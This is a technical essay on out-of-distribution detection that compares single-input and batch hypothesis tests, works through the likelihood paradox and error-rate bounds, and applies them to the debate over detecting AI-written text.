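# Single-sample and multi-sample out-of-distribution detection: how detection power grows with the number of test inputs

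## Testing one input and testing a batch

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising data that differ from a machine-learning model's training data. It is needed because most models return an answer for any input. A classifier trained to tell cats from trucks will label a photograph of a house number "cat" or "truck", sometimes with high confidence, and an OOD detector should flag that photograph. The detector can test inputs one at a time or several together as a batch. A batch usually provides more evidence than a single input, but how much more depends on what the detector measures, how many of the inputs are OOD, and whether the inputs are independent of one another.

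Both versions are hypothesis tests. Write P for the distribution that produced the training data (the in-distribution) and Q for some other distribution. In the single-input problem the detector sees one input x and chooses between

H₀: x comes from P  and  H₁: x comes from some Q different from P.

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, set the problem out in this way, and *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) follows them. In the batch problem the detector sees M inputs, all of them independent draws from one unknown distribution Q, and chooses between

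H₀: Q = P  and  H₁: Q ≠ P.

*A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (K, S and Krishnan, 2026) uses this formulation. The detector gives one verdict for the whole batch, and setting M = 1 recovers the single-input problem. The detector usually has no description of Q. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) assumes no knowledge of Q, so its test is an omnibus test, meaning that it is aimed at every alternative at once.

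### Scores, thresholds and error rates

Nearly every detector computes a number from the input, called a score, and rejects the input as OOD if the score reaches a threshold. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) combines the score and threshold in a single formula.

Suppose a detector gives higher scores to inputs that seem more out-of-distribution (OOD). Ten held-out in-distribution inputs score 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 10, and four OOD inputs score 4.5, 7.5, 9.5 and 12. If the detector rejects everything above 9, it wrongly rejects one of the ten in-distribution inputs, so its false-alarm rate, α, is 0.1. It catches two of the four OOD inputs, so its power is 0.5. Lowering the threshold to 7 raises the power to 0.75 but also raises the false-alarm rate to 0.3.

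Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other, so researchers often report a measure that does not depend on the threshold. The AUROC is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots power against false-alarm rate. It equals the probability that a random OOD input scores as more foreign than a random in-distribution one. In the example, the OOD input has the higher score in 30 of the 40 possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Random scoring would give 0.5, and a value below 0.5 means that OOD inputs tend to score as less foreign than in-distribution ones.

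For a batch, the detector must first turn M inputs into one number, and the simplest way is to average their scores. Averages vary less than single scores do. Of the 10,000 possible batches of four drawn with replacement from the ten familiar scores, only 35 average above 9, so the old threshold is now much stricter than necessary. A detector that rejects averages of 7.5 or more has a false-alarm rate of almost exactly 0.1 and rejects 191 of the 256 possible batches of four OOD scores. Power rises from 0.5 to about 0.75, with the same score and nearly the same false-alarm rate.

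### Log-likelihood as a score

An obvious score is how probable the input is under a model of the training data. Deep generative models are neural networks that learn a whole distribution, usually to produce new images or text. They matter here only because they assign an input x a log-likelihood, log p(x). Flows compute it by mapping an image reversibly to a simple distribution, such as a Gaussian, and correcting for how the map stretches space. Autoregressive models predict each pixel from the ones before it and add up the log-probabilities. Variational autoencoders (VAEs) describe the image through hidden variables, and their log-likelihood has to be approximated.

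Given such a model, one can reject inputs whose log-likelihood is too low, a one-sided test that Christopher Bishop proposed in 1994. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues showed in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018) that this test, which had long seemed safe, can fail. They trained a flow called Glow on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs of animals and vehicles, and tested it on SVHN, a set of house numbers photographed from the street. The house numbers averaged 2.389 bits per dimension, compared with 3.464 for CIFAR-10 test images. A lower figure means a likelier image, so on average the model assigned higher likelihood to the house numbers, which it had never seen.

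Over the d = 3,072 dimensions of each image (32 × 32 pixels in three colours), that gap adds up to a log-likelihood about 3,300 bits higher for the average house number. The whole histogram of SVHN likelihoods sits to the right of the CIFAR-10 one, so a few odd images do not explain the gap. The team found the same thing with PixelCNN, an autoregressive model, and with a VAE, and also when they trained on clothing images and tested on handwritten digits. However, a Glow trained on SVHN does not assign higher likelihoods to CIFAR-10. *WAIC, but Why?* (Choi, Jang and Alemi, 2018) independently reported that likelihood models can assign large likelihoods to samples from other datasets.

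This makes a detector that rejects unlikely images worse than chance. In *Revisiting Flow Generative Models for Group-wise Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Jiang, Sun and Yu (2022) measured an AUROC of 0.16 for single SVHN images against CIFAR-10 with a different flow, RealNVP. Reversing the rule to reject images that are too likely would raise this to 0.84, but it would lower the same model's AUROC on CelebA, a set of celebrity faces, from 0.65 to 0.35.

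K and colleagues call the effect the "likelihood paradox", and it also occurs in newer models. In *Deep Networks Favor Simple Data*, Lu, Hao and Chen (2026) ranked CIFAR-10 images by the density that several networks assign to them, including Glow, the autoregressive models PixelCNN++ and iGPT, and a diffusion model. All of the networks ranked smooth, plain images highest and busy ones lowest. The rankings largely agree with how well JPEG compresses each image (a rank correlation of 0.90 for PixelCNN++ and 0.73 for iGPT). Glow and iGPT produced nearly the same ranking even after training on a single complicated photograph. House numbers are simple images, so on this account their high likelihood is one case of a general tendency to assign higher density to simple images.

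Researchers disagree about why the preference exists. Zhang and colleagues blame errors in the fitted model. Nalisnick and colleagues argued in 2019 that high density was the wrong thing to look for, and proposed a typicality test, which rejects a batch when its average log-likelihood is too far above or below the expected value.

### Groups that are unusual only together

Averaging scores assumes that every foreign input's score shows at least a faint sign that the input is foreign, but some scores show none. Jiang and colleagues distinguish two kinds of anomalous group and credit the distinction to *Hierarchical Probabilistic Models for Group Anomaly Detection* (Xiong, Póczos and colleagues, 2011). *Group Anomaly Detection using Flexible Genre Models*, a related paper by Xiong, Póczos and Schneider, names the two kinds most clearly. A point-based anomaly is a group whose members are each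 anomalous, while in a distribution-based anomaly the members look normal but the group as a whole does not. Their example is an article that contains both "machine learning" and "gummy bears", phrases that are unsurprising separately but might be surprising together.

Fraud is a similar case. *Deep Learning for Anomaly Detection* (2019), a survey, reproduces a card statement in which a restaurant bill for $1,127.80 stands out by itself, while a $75 charge at a filling-station shop stands out only because it is repeated.

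Particle physics depends on this kind of reasoning. The Higgs boson appeared as a slight excess of certain kinds of collision over a vast background of known physics. As Muandet and Schölkopf (2013), in *One-Class Support Measure Machines for Group Anomaly Detection*, point out, the individual collisions need not be anomalous, and looking at them one by one is not enough. (The example is harder than the batch problem above, since almost all of the collisions in such a batch are ordinary background.)

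A detector that finds one of the two kinds of anomaly can miss the other. Xiong, Póczos and Schneider generated 50 groups of about 100 points each from three clusters. Normal groups drew on the clusters either equally or in proportions of 84, 8 and 8 per cent. Two anomalous groups used the same clusters in unfamiliar proportions, and a third consisted of stray points between the clusters. A score based on the likelihood of the data found the stray points but missed the unfamiliar proportions. Two models that used only the proportions did the reverse, because they represented the stray points as an even mixture of the three clusters. With only three anomalous groups, this is more an illustration than a measurement, but it shows that a detector cannot use information that its summary of a batch leaves out.

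Jiang and colleagues built a smaller example that allows exact calculation. Each point has two coordinates with mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is +0.5 under P and −0.5 under Q. The two distributions overlap heavily around the origin, and either coordinate taken alone has the same distribution in both. Scoring single points by log-likelihood gives an AUROC of 0.57, hardly better than chance. Their batch tests, which compare whole distributions, reached 0.67 for batches of 10, 0.77 for 20 and about 0.97 for 100.

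They conclude that only group-wise methods can detect a distribution-based anomaly. Their example does not quite support a claim that strong. A detector designed with knowledge of Q could score each point by the product of its coordinates, which tends to be positive under P and negative under Q. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees shows that the AUROC of this score is the probability that three times one exponential variable exceeds another, independent one, which is 3/4. This score does better with one point than their test does with ten, so whether a single point looks normal depends on the detector and the prior knowledge built into it.

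Still, 0.75 is the most that any single-input score can achieve on this pair. Zhang and colleagues prove more generally that where P and Q overlap, no test of a single input is free of error, even with perfect knowledge of P. But if P and Q differ at all, a suitable test on a large enough batch of independent draws can bring both error rates as close to zero as one likes.

### What each verdict is for

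Testing a batch is not always better than testing one input. Zhang and colleagues note that a detector guarding a classifier must decide on one input at a time, because the classifier has to decide what to do with each image. The detector can then stop an input before the classifier acts on it, or pass it to a person.

A batch test gives no result until the whole batch has arrived. With M = 100, the classifier has by then acted on the first 99 inputs, unless the system held them back. A rejection indicates that the source has changed, perhaps because of a new camera or a new group of users, but it doesn't identify which inputs were responsible. The sensible response is to inspect the source, recalibrate or retrain.

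False alarms also have different consequences in the two settings. If each test has a false-alarm rate of 0.05, a single-input detector wrongly flags about 50 of 1,000 in-distribution inputs. A detector that tests the same inputs in batches of 100 runs ten tests and raises 0.5 false alarms on average, which leaves far less work for whoever investigates alarms. But each false alarm puts 100 good inputs under suspicion, so the expected number of inputs affected is still 50.

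Jiang and colleagues tried to get the benefit of a batch from a single image. They made altered copies of it by rotating, cropping and recolouring, and ran their batch test on the copies. With RealNVP trained on CIFAR-10, the results compare with those for genuine batches as follows:

| OOD images | Log-likelihood, one image | Ten copies of one image | Forty copies of one image | Ten different images |
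|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.16 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.99 |
| CelebA (faces) | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.89 |
| LSUN (indoor and outdoor scenes) | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.66 |

The figures are AUROCs, and those for copies and batches come from the version of the test that compares the inputs with the flow's own reference distribution. Copies help a great deal on house numbers, mostly because the test no longer relies on the likelihood. On faces and scenes they do worse than the plain likelihood, and going from ten copies to forty changes almost nothing, since the extra copies are still versions of the same photograph.

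The batch problem assumes that the M inputs are independent, which excludes such repetition, but real inputs are often dependent. Consecutive camera frames resemble one another much as the altered copies do, so a batch of 100 may hold only as much information as a few independent images. The problem also assumes a pure batch, in which all inputs come from P or all come from Q, an assumption Jiang and colleagues make explicitly. In ordinary use, a batch is more likely to contain a few foreign inputs among many familiar ones, as in the collision data, and averaging dilutes their effect.

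The remaining assumption is that P is known. In practice a detector has a fitted model, a reference set of N in-distribution inputs, or both. K and colleagues use the trained model in place of P, so they need no reference set when the detector is in use. The risk is that the detector mistakes an error in the model for a difference between Q and P. A larger batch makes this more likely, even when the inputs are in-distribution. Jiang and colleagues saw a similar effect when they trained Glow on SVHN and tested it on CIFAR-10, using the model's own reference distribution. The AUROC was 0.10 for batches of five and 0.01 for batches of ten, so the detector ranked the larger batches wrongly more often. When they compared the same batches with training images instead, the AUROC was 0.92 and 0.99.

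## How power grows when the alternative is known

The maximum power of any detector is easiest to calculate when its designer knows both P and Q exactly. Designers of OOD detectors almost never do, but the calculation gives an upper bound on the power of all such detectors and shows how fast that bound rises with the batch size M.

### The likelihood-ratio test

Let p(x) and q(x) be the probabilities, or probability densities, of an input x under P and Q. Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved in 1933 that a test that rejects x when the likelihood ratio q(x)/p(x) is above a threshold has at least as much power as any other test with the same false-alarm rate.

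A test is a set of inputs to reject, and each input x in the set adds p(x) to the false-alarm rate and q(x) to the power. For a given false-alarm rate α, power is therefore greatest when inputs are added in decreasing order of q(x)/p(x) until the false-alarm rate reaches α. The one-sided likelihood test uses p(x) alone, so it ignores how much each input would add to the power. This is a weakness because an input can be likely under P and still be far more likely under Q.

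For a batch of independent inputs, the probabilities multiply. The likelihood ratios therefore multiply too, and their logarithms add:

Λ = log [q(x₁)/p(x₁)] + … + log [q(x_M)/p(x_M)].

The best batch test compares the sum of the log-ratios with a single threshold. Each term is negative on average under P and positive on average under Q, so the gap between the expected totals for in-distribution and OOD batches widens as M grows. Averaging the scores in a batch is therefore optimal if the score is the log-ratio, but averaging a different score can lose much of the evidence.

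Knowing Q can greatly increase detection power. For the correlated pairs of Jiang and colleagues, the log-ratio is −4/3 times the product of the two coordinates, and no other score does better than this log-ratio on a single point. Summing it over ten points gives an AUROC of 0.99, compared with 0.67 for their batch tests, which did not use Q.

### Total variation and the smallest possible error

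Any test rejects some set A of possible inputs. Its false-alarm rate is P(A), and it misses an OOD input with probability 1 − Q(A), so its two error rates add up to 1 − [Q(A) − P(A)]. The total variation between P and Q, TV(P, Q), is the largest value of Q(A) − P(A) over all sets A. It also equals half the sum of |p(x) − q(x)| over all inputs. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never produce the same input. The smallest possible sum of the two error rates is therefore 1 − TV(P, Q), and a test that rejects whenever q(x) > p(x) achieves it.

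In *Who Wrote This?*, an essay on the mathematics of detecting AI-written text, Schnell (2026) points out that this limit applies to a particular observation, and that collecting more evidence changes the observation. If P^M and Q^M are the distributions of M independent inputs, the smallest possible sum of error rates is 1 − TV(P^M, Q^M), which never rises as M grows.

How fast the sum of the two error rates falls with M depends on more than TV(P, Q). In both of the following examples, the total variation for one input is 0.1. In the first, each input is a coin toss that lands heads with probability 0.45 under P and 0.55 under Q. In the second, a mark appears on a tenth of the inputs from Q and never on inputs from P. A detector that looks for the mark raises no false alarms, and it misses an OOD batch of M inputs only if none has the mark, which happens with probability 0.9^M. With 44 inputs,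 its error rates add up to less than 0.01. Reaching the same total in the coin example takes about 660 tosses.

The Bhattacharyya coefficient, BC, tells the two cases apart. It is the sum (or integral) of √(p(x)q(x)) over all inputs, and it runs from 1 for identical distributions to 0 for distributions that do not overlap. Since the square root of a product is the product of the square roots, the coefficient for M independent inputs is simply BC^M. *Detecting weighted hidden cliques* (2025) proves a pair of bounds that, for a batch, become

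1 − √(1 − BC^(2M)) ≤ 1 − TV(P^M, Q^M) ≤ BC^M.

BC is 0.995 for the coin and 0.949 for the mark. After 100 inputs, the upper bound on the sum of the error rates is still 0.61 for the coin but only 0.005 for the mark. A bound in *Lower Bounds on Information Requirements for Causal Network Inference* (2021) implies that no batch detector can have an AUROC above 1 − BC^(4M)/6.

### Two exponential rates

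For large M, the errors fall exponentially at a rate that depends on what the designer holds fixed. If α is fixed at some value, such as 0.01, Stein's lemma says that the probability of missing an OOD batch falls roughly as e^(−M·D), where D is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log [p(x)/q(x)] over inputs drawn from P. To keep α fixed, the detector has to accept nearly all batches that look typical of P, and e^(−M·D) is roughly the probability that Q produces such a batch.

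A designer may instead want to minimise the sum of the two error rates, which means that false alarms must become rarer too. The sum falls roughly as e^(−M·C), where C is the Chernoff information:

C = −log of the smallest value, for s between 0 and 1, of Σ p(x)^(1−s) q(x)^s.

At s = ½, the sum over x is the Bhattacharyya coefficient (BC), so C is at least −log BC. C never exceeds D, because reducing both errors is harder than reducing one.

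### A Gaussian example

Suppose a detector's scores are Gaussian with variance 1, and their mean is 0 under P and 0.5 under Q, so the standardised gap δ is 0.5. The log-ratio for a score x is δx − δ²/2. This is linear in x, so the best possible batch test averages the scores.

The average of M scores has a standard deviation of 1/√M. A standard Gaussian variable exceeds 2.326 with probability 0.01, so a false-alarm rate of 0.01 calls for a threshold of 2.326/√M. Under Q the average is centred on δ, which is δ√M standard deviations above zero. Hence

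power = Φ(δ√M − 2.326),

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. The AUROC is Φ(δ√(M/2)), because the difference between an OOD average and an in-distribution one has mean δ and variance 2/M.

| M | Power at α = 0.01 | AUROC | Smallest possible sum of error rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 0.23 | 0.87 | 0.43 |
| 25 | 0.57 | 0.96 | 0.21 |
| 50 | 0.89 | 0.99 | 0.08 |
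| 100 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.01 |

With a single input, the detector flags OOD data barely more often than it raises false alarms. The AUROC can also overstate performance at low false-alarm rates. At M = 10 it is fairly high (0.87), but a detector limited to 1 per cent false alarms still misses more than three-quarters of OOD batches.

In this example D is δ²/2, or 0.125, and C is δ²/8, or about 0.031. For M = 100, e^(−M·D) is about 0.000004, while the true probability of a miss is about 0.004, a thousand times larger. Stein's lemma gives the eventual rate of decline but is a poor guide to the error at ordinary batch sizes, where the power formula is still accurate.

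Solving the formula for M gives the batch size needed for a chosen power. For a power of 0.9 at α = 0.01, M must be at least (2.326 + 1.282)²/δ², or about 13/δ². That is 53 inputs when δ is 0.5 and about 1,300 when δ is 0.1. Lowering the false-alarm rate α from 0.01 to 0.0001 only increases the batch size at δ = 0.5 from 53 to about 100.

The square appears because the gap between the summed scores grows in proportion to M, while their random spread grows in proportion to √M. The ratio of gap to spread therefore grows only as √M, so halving δ requires four times as many inputs. Most small differences behave the same way, Gaussian or not. If some inputs are slightly more likely under Q than under P, others must be slightly less likely, and in the KL divergence these effects cancel except for a term in the square of the difference. The telltale mark is an exception because it never occurs under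 P, and the required batch size grows only in inverse proportion to the mark's frequency.

### The dispute over AI-written text

Two papers from 2023 used total variation to reach opposite conclusions about whether AI-written text is detectable. Let P now be the distribution of human-written texts and Q that of texts from a large language model (LLM). Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, started from the fact that power can exceed the false-alarm rate by at most TV(P, Q). This keeps the whole curve of power against false alarms below a line, and the area under that line gives

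AUROC ≤ ½ + TV − TV²/2.

A total variation of 0.1 limits the AUROC to 0.595. To catch 90 per cent of AI texts with a false alarm rate of 1 per cent, a detector needs a total variation of at least 0.89. The team argued that better LLMs will imitate human writing more closely, so the total variation will shrink and even the best detector will become unreliable.

The bound is valid, but the evidence that the total variation shrinks is weak. In one experiment, the team trained small neural networks on artificial three-token sequences, and the larger networks came closer to the true distribution. In the other, they compared web text with the output of four sizes of GPT-2, an early LLM. Because estimating total variation on real text is extremely difficult, they first sorted the vocabulary into five groups and replaced every token with its group. The estimates fell as the models grew. But grouping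 tokens can reduce the total variation and never increases it, so a small estimate does not mean that the original texts are hard to tell apart.

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, accepted the bound and changed the observation. Someone who suspects that a social-media account is a bot can read many of its posts. If the posts are independent draws from one source, the relevant quantity is TV(P^M, Q^M), which approaches 1 exponentially fast however small TV(P, Q) may be. (A sequential test can even decide while the posts are still arriving, as in *Online Detection of LLM-Generated Texts via Sequential Hypothesis Testing by Betting* (2024).)

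Their main theorem states that, for a single-text total variation of t, reaching an AUROC of A requires on the order of (1/t²) log (1/(1 − A)) texts. The proof, which counts how many texts fall in a region that the LLM favours, shows that this many texts are enough, but not that they are necessary. For t = 0.1 and A = 0.99, the formula in the proof gives 530 texts, whereas the coin above needs about 270 tosses and the telltale mark only 38 inputs.

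The proof also assumes that the best detector always reaches the AUROC bound of Sadasivan and colleagues, which is only an upper limit. Using the guaranteed minimum, (1 + TV)/2, instead raises the figure of 530 to 921. These corrections change the numbers but not the central claim that any fixed difference becomes detectable with enough independent texts.

The experiments in the reply are less convincing than the mathematics. In one, a simple classifier's AUROC rose from 0.73 with one text to 0.97 with two. If the scores were roughly Gaussian, a second independent text would raise the AUROC only to about 0.81, so much of the gain probably came from retraining the classifier on pairs. In another, the estimated AUROC of the best possible detector rose from 0.58 with single words to 0.97 with six-word sequences. But such sequences seldom recur, so even two samples of human writing would seem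 to have little in common by this measure.

Schnell sees no contradiction between the two papers, since one is about distributions moving closer together and the other is about collecting more evidence of the difference that remains. In practice, the outcome depends on which happens faster. *Uncertainty in Authorship* (2025), which takes the pessimistic side, cites Pinsker's inequality, by which the total variation is at most √(D/2), where D is the KL divergence. KL divergences add over independent texts, so for M texts the limit becomes √(M·D/2). If D were 0.0001, reaching a total variation of 0.9 would take at least 16,200 texts, which is more than a student will write, though a busy bot might produce that many.

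### Are texts from one source independent?

The optimistic reply assumes that the pieces of evidence are independent, since only then can their likelihood ratios be multiplied. Schnell describes a detector that flags 95 per cent of AI-written essays and 5 per cent of human ones. If 1 per cent of essays are AI-written, a flagged essay has only about a 16 per cent chance of being AI-written. Each independent flag multiplies the odds by 19, so for a writer who uses AI either always or never, two such flags would raise the chance to 78 per cent and three to 99 per cent. But if the detector flagged the first essay because its author writes in plain, predictable phrases, it will probably flag the author's other essays for the same reason, and those flags add little evidence.

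Detectors respond to such habits. Schnell describes a 2023 experiment by Weixin Liang and colleagues in which seven detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61.3 per cent of 91 English essays by non-native speakers. The essays that all seven flagged were unusually predictable to a language model. Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, examined 135,389 academic manuscripts by non-native speakers before and after professional editing. Across 13 detectors, false-alarm rates on human-written text ranged from 0 to 100 per cent, and the same edits raised some detectors' scores and lowered others'. *Who Writes What* (2025) found that detector results also vary with a writer's language proficiency and sex, although the differences between the sexes were small.

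When texts from the same source share a habit, their scores are correlated, which limits how much power more texts can add. In the Gaussian example, suppose any two scores from the same source have a correlation of 0.1, under both P and Q. The variance of the average is then (1 + 0.1(M − 1))/M, which never falls below 0.1. At M = 100, the correlation reduces the power from almost 1 to 0.21, and adding more texts cannot raise it above 0.23, the power of ten independent texts. A detector that ignores the correlation and keeps its old threshold has a false-alarm rate of 0.24 at M = 100 instead of 0.01.

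Chakraborty and colleagues extend their theorem to dependent texts, where ρ measures how closely each text follows the average of the earlier ones. But the guarantee disappears if all the texts form one dependent group and ρ is at least t/2. With t = 0.1, a ρ of 0.05 is enough to remove it. Their conclusion that detection remains possible for any t above zero therefore does not follow for texts by a single author.

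Dependence reduces detection power less when it fades with distance. Each word in a text depends heavily on the words just before it and much less on those several pages back, so a long text keeps providing new evidence. *A Training-free Method for LLM Text Attribution* (2025) proves that, in a test for one known LLM, both error rates fall exponentially with the length of the text, even though the words are dependent. An author's style creates dependence that does not fade this way and that carries over from one text to the next.

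The false-alarm rate also depends on how results from several texts are combined. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested two commercial detectors on university applications from before the release of ChatGPT. False alarms were rare for single essays but more common for applicants, who each submit several, as one would expect if a single flagged essay is enough to flag the applicant. With five independent essays and a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent for each, that rule wrongly flags 4.9 per cent of honest applicants. Adding up the log-ratios and setting one threshold for the total avoids the problem, provided that the threshold allows for dependence between essays.

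### Single texts and edited texts in 2026

LLMs can still identify single AI-written texts, despite the predicted convergence of human and machine writing. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI*, asked current LLMs to judge documents from 24 benchmark collections, one at a time. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon detected 97 per cent of the fully AI-written texts and wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human ones. Since power minus the false-alarm rate cannot exceed the total variation, the total variation on these collections must be about 0.97 or more. The false-alarm rate may be higher on newer material, since the model flagged 0.5 per cent of 812 recent news articles that a commercial detector had labelled human.

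This result is consistent with the argument for larger samples, because a single text is already a sample of many words, 751 on average in this case. Detection was harder when a person supplied the ideas and an AI wrote or polished the prose. The leading models recognised this prose as AI-written in only 77 to 81 per cent of cases. Some of these texts were edited very lightly, and in one collection the editing changed a median of 2 per cent of the words.

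Enough editing can make LLM text impossible to detect, however long the text is. *Robust Detection of LLM-Generated Text under Contamination* (Li, Chakraborty and Tewari, 2026) considers an editor who can replace a share ε of an LLM's words in any way. It also allows for many human writers, each with their own word probabilities, so a detector has to distinguish the LLM from every one of them. For each writer, there is a maximum ratio of the LLM's probability for a next word to the writer's, and r is the smallest of these maximums. If ε is at least 1 − 1/r, the editor can make the LLM's output follow exactly the same distribution as the text of the writer with that smallest maximum. The detector's false positive and false negative rates then add up to at least 1 for texts of any length.

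If r is 1.25, for example, replacing a fifth of the words is enough. Below the boundary, Li and colleagues construct a test whose miss rate falls exponentially with text length while its false alarm rate tends to zero.

That test limits how strongly any one word can count as evidence of human authorship. Without this limit, a few inserted words that the LLM would hardly ever choose can outweigh hundreds of others. Li and colleagues applied the same idea, called clipping, to existing detectors. In one experiment, they replaced 20 per cent of the machine text with human passages at random positions and aimed for a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent. Clipping raised the share of texts caught by Binoculars, a detector that compares two language models' predictions, by 27 percentage points.

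## Detection when the alternative is unknown

The likelihood-ratio test requires Q, which the designer of an OOD detector seldom knows. The designer has to choose a score from knowledge of P alone, and Zhang and colleagues proved that every such choice leaves some alternatives undetectable, even if P is known exactly. Some batch tests can detect any fixed alternative if given enough inputs, but the number required can be enormous.

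### Every single-input test has blind spots

Proposition 1 of Zhang and colleagues applies to any score φ that turns an input x into a number. It assumes only that, with positive probability under P, the score takes a value that several different inputs could have produced. Then some Q different from P gives φ(x) exactly the same distribution as P does. Whichever scores the detector rejects, it rejects them equally often under both distributions, so its power against Q equals its false-alarm rate and its AUROC is 0.5.

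The proof constructs such a Q. Suppose that four images have the same score and that P gives each a probability of 0.01. Q can give two of them 0.005 each and the other two 0.015 each. The score then has the same distribution under Q as under P, although Q differs from P.

In principle a single number can encode a whole input, for example by interleaving the digits of its coordinates, and the proposition does not apply to such a score. But the detector must still either accept or reject the input. Moving Q's probability around among the rejected inputs, or among the accepted ones, does not change how often the detector rejects. So every test of a single input has blind spots, unless there are only two possible inputs.

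*Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* extends the proposition to pairs of alternatives. For any score that meets the assumption, there are two distributions, different from P and from each other, under which the score has the same distribution as it does under P. The score therefore can't distinguish either kind of OOD input from inputs drawn from P, or one kind from the other. As a remedy, the paper proposes using many statistics at once, which compare an image with a diffusion model's reconstructions of it at several noise levels.

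With CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution, this did not improve plain detection, with an average AUROC of 0.83 against 0.84 for the best single score. It did help to identify which of five kinds of OOD image an input was. A small network trained on labelled examples was right 71 per cent of the time, compared with at most 53 per cent for single scores. However, ten existing scores together also reached 71 per cent, so on CIFAR-10 the gain came from having several statistics and not from the diffusion model. On ImageNet, a larger and more varied photo collection, the new statistics reached 62 per cent, against 34 per cent for the ten scores. Adding statistics makes the blind spot smaller but does not remove it, because the proof still applies whenever some different inputs have the same values for all the statistics.

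Proposition 1 shows that for every test there is some Q that it cannot detect. Any Q that differs from P can still be detected by some other test, because some set of inputs is more probable under Q than under P, and a test that rejects that set has power above its false-alarm rate. Zhang and colleagues call unconstrained single-sample detection "impossible", but they prove only that no test is guaranteed to beat chance against every alternative. Their result does not establish whether the OOD data a detector receives in practice will be among the alternatives it cannot detect.

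### The sign-flip example

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the proposition with points in the plane. Under P, the two coordinates are independent standard Gaussians. A point from Q is a point from P with the sign of its second coordinate flipped if the two signs differ. The signs always agree under Q, but only half the time under P.

The log-likelihood under P is −log 2π − (x₁² + x₂²)/2, which depends only on the distance from the origin. Flipping a sign doesn't change that distance, so the log-likelihood has the same distribution for points from Q as for points from P.

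A larger batch does not help, because the inputs are independent and the M log-likelihoods therefore have the same joint distribution under P and Q. No statistic computed from them, such as their average, maximum or histogram, can distinguish P from Q. Zhang and colleagues point out that the typicality test also fails here, because it uses only log-likelihoods.

A test on the signs detects Q quickly. All M points of a batch have agreeing signs with probability 1 under Q and 2^(−M) under P. If 2^(−M) is greater than α, the test can reject only some of the batches in which all signs agree, and it may pick these at random. Its power is then α·2^M. Once 2^(−M) falls to α or below, it can reject all of them, so

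power = min(1, α·2^M).

By the Neyman-Pearson result, no test does better against this Q. For α = 0.01, the powers are:

| Batch size M | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any test on log-likelihoods | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Test on sign agreement | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.64 | 1 |

With a single point, the better score looks almost as useless as the blind one, but seven points are enough for certain detection.

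The sign test also misses some changes. It has no power if the signs always disagree, although a test that rejects both extremes fixes this and needs only one more point. It also cannot detect a doubling of both coordinates, which the log-likelihood detects easily.

### Overlapping supports

The support of P is, roughly, the set of inputs that P can produce. Zhang and colleagues state in Proposition 2 that if Q sometimes produces inputs in the support of P, every single-input test has a non-zero probability of error. Whichever verdict a test gives an input that could have come from either distribution, that verdict will sometimes be wrong. The proposition does not give the size of the error, which depends on the total variation between P and Q.

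For continuous data, the proposition needs the stronger condition that the overlap has positive probability under both distributions. Another example in the same paper shows why. The alternative R is formed by moving each point of P onto the diagonal x₁ = x₂ while keeping its distance from the origin. Every point of R lies in the support of P, but P produces exactly equal coordinates with probability zero, so a test that rejects points with equal coordinates makes no errors. The original statement is correct for digital images, which have finitely many possible values.

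Zhang and colleagues apply the proposition to the likelihood paradox. If house numbers were possible draws from the CIFAR-10 distribution, even a perfect detector would sometimes confuse them with CIFAR-10 images. They find this implausible and attribute the paradox to the fitted model instead, though they concede that nobody can test whether the two distributions have separate supports.

When the supports do overlap, a better model of P can be a worse detector. The same team treated the images generated by one Glow model as the in-distribution and trained a smaller Glow on 40,000 of them. The smaller model fitted the images less well (3.67 bits per dimension against 3.45), but it detected celebrity faces with an AUROC of 0.98, compared with 0.96 for the model that generated the images.

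*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives a simpler case. In-distribution inputs are Gaussian with mean 0 and OOD inputs are Gaussian with mean 2, both with variance 1. The true in-distribution log-likelihood gives an AUROC of 0.855. A badly wrong model, whose mean is far to the left of both, gives 0.921, because its likelihood falls as x rises and so ranks inputs exactly as the likelihood ratio does. A designer who did not know Q would have no reason to choose that model over one with its mean far to the right, which would give 0.079.

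### What a batch adds

Even a two-input test can avoid a weakness that all single-input tests share. Suppose that P is a fair coin and Q is a coin that lands heads with some other probability h. With one toss, the power of any test is a straight-line function of h, so a test whose power is above the false-alarm rate for coins biased towards heads has power below that rate for coins biased towards tails.

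With two tosses, the test can reject when they match. The probability of a match is

h² + (1 − h)² = ½ + 2(h − ½)²,

which is smallest for a fair coin. The test has a false-alarm rate of ½ and a higher power against every biased coin, in either direction. The advantage is slight (0.52 against 0.50 when h is 0.6), but it grows with more tosses.

When the data fall into a finite number of categories, a test can detect any fixed alternative if the batch is large enough. The observed share of each category approaches its true probability as M grows, so the test can reject when the shares are too far from those expected under P, with a tolerance that shrinks slowly as M grows. This test is consistent, meaning that its power tends to 1 against every fixed Q other than P. Consistent tests also exist for continuous data, including the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test when each input is a single number.

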